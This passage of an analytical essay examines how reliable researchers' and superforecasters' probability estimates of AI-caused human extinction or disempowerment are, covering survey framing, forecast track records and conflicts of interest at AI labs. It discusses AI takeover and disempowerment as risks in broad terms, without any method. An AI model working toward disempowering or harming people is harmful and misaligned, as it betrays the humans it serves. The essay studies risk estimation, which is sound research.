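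She is right that 5 percent is not a clumsy way of writing one in a million. But the experiment suggests that the graduates may have had no number in mind, only a feeling that the event was unlikely, and relied on the question to judge what number fit that feeling. Five seems small on a scale from 0 to 100, and one in a million seems reasonable after reading about lightning. If so, the answers of 10 and 50 percent could shift along with the 5s if the question changed, and the shape of the distribution would not show that the estimates are reliable.

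Grace has better arguments. As far as she knows, researchers have observed the effect only once. The lower answers aren't necessarily more accurate, since showing people a list of freak accidents suggests to them that the answer should be tiny. She also notes that respondents who had thought more about the subject didn't give lower numbers, though they presumably had more chances to compare the risk with other rare events. That is suggestive at best, because those respondents may differ from their colleagues in other ways. Grace and colleagues accept that a similar effect might apply to their participants, though they expect training in AI and mathematics to weaken it.

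AI Impacts could test this by showing the lightning example to a few hundred randomly chosen respondents in its next survey. Until somebody does, it isn't safe to assume that the 5 percent is right even to within a factor of ten. This is a serious weakness in the surveys as a measure of risk. It also makes them a weaker record of opinion, because respondents who answer "5 percent" may hold that view with less conviction than the number suggests. The ratings of how much concern each scenario deserves are less affected, since respondents don't give them as probabilities.

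### One number for extinction and disempowerment

AI Impacts combines extinction and disempowerment in one phrase, but they could come about in different ways. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that the collapse of civilization does not imply extinction. People live all over the planet, and some depend on modern infrastructure much less than others, so a process that destroyed the world's institutions would need an additional mechanism to kill all the survivors. Disempowerment would not need that mechanism and might happen without anyone dying. Judging the chance of extinction would involve studying things like engineered pathogens and how isolated populations survive, while judging the chance of disempowerment would involve studying how companies and governments hand over decisions to machines. A government can't tell from a combined estimate of 10 percent which of the two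 risks to work on.

Grace and colleagues note that answers to the direct question were close to those for an "extremely bad" outcome on the five-outcome question. They take this to suggest that most of the extremely bad outcomes respondents imagined were extinction or disempowerment. The inference is weak because the medians were close but the means weren't.

The combined phrase also makes it easy to confuse estimates of very different risks. Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent was for AI killing all humans within the next decade, according to a Bloomberg article that Insider.gr carried in Greek. A survey respondent's answer of 10 percent covers both extinction and disempowerment and, in two of the three variants, has no time limit. Hubinger is far more alarmed than that respondent, although a headline would give both estimates as "10 percent".

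The combined answer is therefore a poor measure of extinction risk, but it is a sound record of opinion as long as people quote the whole phrase.

### Superforecasters and AI experts

Karger and colleagues asked only about human extinction, and participants in their tournament estimated the probability that AI would cause it by 2100. They included 59 specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and biological risks, 15 specialists in existential risk generally, and 88 *superforecasters*, people with a measured record of unusually accurate predictions. The table shows their medians as Grace and colleagues report them, with a range for how much each could plausibly have varied by chance.

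| Group | Median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00–4.03% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49–10.00% |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9–14.0% |

The AI experts' 3 percent fits the AI Impacts surveys fairly well, since one would expect a lower number for extinction alone by a set date. Their interval is very wide, so the exact figure matters little. The superforecasters' median is about an eighth of the experts' figure, which is the more serious challenge to researchers' estimates because superforecasters are known for forecasting well and researchers are not. Grace and colleagues themselves say that subject-matter experts have forecast poorly in other fields and that there are no established methods for making judgments like these well.

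Superforecasters built their reputation largely by predicting geopolitical events whose outcomes could soon be checked. Knowing how often governments fall or treaties get signed may not help them forecast the effects of an unprecedented technology through 2100. The closest available test is how well each group has predicted short-term AI progress.

Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were the main group that expected too much, and only by a little. Todd writes that you would have done pretty well by assuming that what they predicted for the next six months would take six to 18 months. He also scored his own forecasts from March 2025 and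 found that they were too slow.

This is a point in the AI experts' favor, but 18 months is a short test, and AI progressed quickly throughout. Fast progress makes the boldest forecasters look best, and they might have looked worst if it had stalled. Todd also scored predictions about what AI systems would be able to do. Being right about that doesn't make someone right about whether such systems will kill people, and nobody can score those predictions yet.

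Predictions about AI progress and predictions about extinction are connected. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study that asked how likely it was that, within a few years, AI would make as much progress in two years as it had in the six from 2018 to 2024. AI forecasting experts gave a median of 20 percent and superforecasters gave 8. When asked to assume that AI systems would outperform human researchers on projects lasting a month, the superforecasters raised their estimate to 18 percent. Their doubts therefore seem to have depended a good deal on how capable they expected AI to become. If their low extinction estimates rest partly on the same expectation, those estimates should rise when AI turns out to be more capable than they thought. The estimates could still stay well below the experts' if superforecasters also doubt that a very capable AI would kill everyone.

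### What happened to the researchers' own forecasts

In 2023 AI Impacts asked respondents when 39 tasks would become feasible. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could achieve it in less than a year if it chose to. About 250 people estimated each task. For all but six tasks, the combined forecast was at least a 50 percent chance of feasibility within ten years.

The respondents' clearest error was about mathematics. According to VentureBeat, they expected AI to need 22 years, until 2045, to prove theorems publishable in today's top mathematics journals, and 27 years to solve long-standing problems such as the Millennium Prize problems. But on 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a collection of mathematical manuscripts, which *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites in a discussion of how far AI might go. The Next Web counted 722 manuscripts,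 all by a model that OpenAI hadn't released to the public. Many came with proofs that a computer program can check line by line, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors.

Journals will take time to judge these papers, and inclusion in a company's own collection isn't peer review. But the milestone requires only that AI be able to prove such theorems, and it would be surprising if none of the 722 were good enough. If at least one is, the combined forecast of 22 years was almost two decades too long. Respondents also expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could do publishable mathematics, and that order no longer looks right.

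The researchers' forecast about the payment website has held up better. In 2023 they thought there was at least a 50 percent chance that by 2028 an AI could build an entire payment processing site from scratch. Nobody seems to have published a test of this exact task. But Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the research group METR estimated that AI development at Anthropic was going roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. Systems that useful to professional programmers can very probably build such a site, though making it secure enough to handle real money is the hard part. If they can, the 2023 forecast was about right or somewhat too late.

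Earlier forecasts had missed in the other direction. Of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts had asked about in 2016, respondents in 2022 and 2023 expected 15 to be achieved later than the 2016 group had. After six or seven more years of evidence, researchers thought most of these tasks were harder than the 2016 group had believed. The record therefore shows large errors that are hard to predict, not that AI researchers always expect too little. Their mistake about mathematics in 2023 doesn't show whether their estimates of catastrophe are too high or too low.

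Forecasts from people who follow AI full time also change quickly. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a 50 percent chance that AI systems would replace the best human AI researchers before 2029. After METR's estimate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all judged in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this would probably happen in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They published in a hurry and warned that their model might contain errors. The latest AI Impacts survey answers date from December 2024, so nobody knows whether the events of 2026 have changed those researchers' views.

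### Why no one can check a 5 percent forecast of extinction

People trust weather forecasters because their thousands of forecasts can be checked. If a forecaster gives a 5 percent chance of rain on 1,000 days and it rains on about 50 of them, her 5 percent forecasts are reliable. Estimates of human extinction can't be checked this way because extinction can happen only once. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes, either extinction or survival can occur even when people judged it unlikely. If humanity is still alive in 2100, that will be consistent with both the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent and a pessimist's estimate of 70 percent, although it will count more against the pessimist's.

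A partial remedy is to collect shorter-term forecasts from the same people and see whose are accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute does this with a panel of computer scientists, economists, technologists and others. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the monthly surveys, which collect numerical forecasts about AI from experts and the public. According to Portfolio, the median expert on the panel expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do. If Todd's scoring is right, that expert is probably underestimating how fast AI will progress.

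In late spring 2026 the institute asked its participants for the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI that kills at least 10 percent of the world's population. This question is better than the AI Impacts one in at least one respect, because deaths are easier to verify than permanent disempowerment. In the article carried by Insider.gr, Bloomberg called the institute's surveys the best attempt it knew of to answer whether AI will kill everyone. It concluded that nobody knows, that the answer is "probably not", and that the odds remain worryingly high. The panel will be more useful in a few years, when enough of its shorter-term forecasts can be checked against what happened. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists the lack of such resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

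Averaging many guesses is another possible remedy. Grace and colleagues note that the average of many noisy predictions can be fairly accurate even if most of them are poor. This works when people make different mistakes that cancel out, but not when they all make the same mistake or copy each other.

AI language models show how estimates can agree because of copying. Kauk put the any-cause question to 241 models and got a median answer of 10 percent, with the middle 90 percent of models between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. Human researchers' answers varied five times as much. In 18 percent of cases, the models' explanations referred to surveys, polls, experts, researchers or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the answers probably echo the training data, so they shouldn't be counted as 241 independent estimates. Something similar could affect AI researchers to a lesser extent. The 5 percent figure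 has been in the news since 2023, and a respondent who has never thought about the question may remember it and give a similar number.

### Should such numbers influence policy?

In a 2024 essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that probabilities of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. The problems above give that view a good deal of support. Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire because many similar houses have burned, and astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike because the laws of motion are well understood. Estimates of AI catastrophe have neither similar past cases nor a well-understood theory to draw on. Geoffrey Hinton, who is himself alarmed, said on the BBC that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill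 Humans*. He added that a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate".

A 5 percent chance of extinction amounts to 400 million expected deaths, and the superforecasters' 0.38 percent to about 30 million. If the lightning format reduced the 5 percent to 1 in 20 million, the result would be 400 expected deaths. A government that used these numbers in a cost-benefit calculation could justify almost any policy, from emergency controls to doing nothing, by choosing whom to ask and in what format.

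Grace gives two reasons for collecting the estimates anyway. The first is that people have often said that nobody who works on AI is worried about extinction, and even rough guesses can show that this is false. The objections to the numbers do little to weaken this argument, because it is about what researchers believe. Her second reason is that governments can't avoid guessing how large a technology's benefits and harms will be when they decide whether to speed it up or regulate it. Where no trustworthy model exists, she thinks the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision.

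The second reason is sound, but it supports taking the danger seriously more than it supports using any particular number. Grace says much the same, calling the forecasts rough estimates that should prompt more careful analysis rather than be acted on exactly. The RAND report makes a similar recommendation. Military planners prepare for scenarios that are plausible and would have grave consequences, without waiting to agree on the probability of an attack. The report also observes that officials usually need to know whether a particular policy would change the risk, and they can't learn that from a 20 percent forecast.

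People who dismiss the risk because the estimates are unreliable tend to overlook that if nobody can estimate the probability of catastrophe, nobody can know that it is close to zero. A skeptic who calls 5 percent baseless and then says the true number is negligible is making another estimate with no better support.

### Who gains from a high or a low number

Researchers' estimates might also be wrong because of who pays them or because of social pressure. Like self-selection into the field, both can push the estimates either way.

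A high estimate of AI risk can benefit the person who gives it. Companies may like the suggestion that their products are powerful enough to end the world, and safety researchers need funders to believe that the danger is real. Mother Jones describes the nonprofits that dominate the safety field as a small world, and mentions that two of the alarmed forecasters it quotes are married to each other. Friends and colleagues who discuss the same arguments every week can become more confident without learning anything new, and their opinions are not fully independent.

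A low estimate can be just as convenient as a high one. Lab employees have salaries and shares to protect, and a company that admits its product might kill everyone invites regulation and lawsuits. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just quit Anthropic in protest, said that executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and express fear in private. This is one person's account, but if it is accurate, public statements from the labs understate the concern inside them.

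Outside inspectors face similar pressure. The METR researchers who estimated Anthropic's speed spent 11 weeks at the company, which then redacted the most important evidence in their report, saying it was proprietary. METR's access depends on Anthropic's permission, which gives evaluators who expect to return a reason to avoid offending the company. Critics doubt that METR can serve as a check on Anthropic.

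Some insiders have openly addressed the conflict of interest. The nonprofit Palisade Research filmed interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and published twelve of them. According to SMARTmania's Czech report on the series, *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her. Her colleague Neel Nanda put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more, which he called absurdly high, and said he would leave if he didn't believe his work reduced the risk. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about half. Palisade says the group isn't representative, because it found people through its own contacts, those who agreed mostly had something to say, and safety teams are overrepresented.

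Nanda's reason for staying illustrates a pressure that outsiders can't easily observe. Someone who thinks AI may kill everyone and still works at a lab needs to believe that being there helps. That belief may be correct, but it also lets them keep the job. A colleague who builds the models and doesn't work on safety can relieve the same discomfort by deciding that the risk is small.

The AI Impacts surveys have an advantage over interviews and open letters because AI Impacts publishes the answers without names. A respondent's estimate can't impress an employer or alarm a funder, so respondents have no reason to give one they don't believe. But anonymity doesn't correct for beliefs that researchers have sincerely come to hold because those beliefs make their careers easier.
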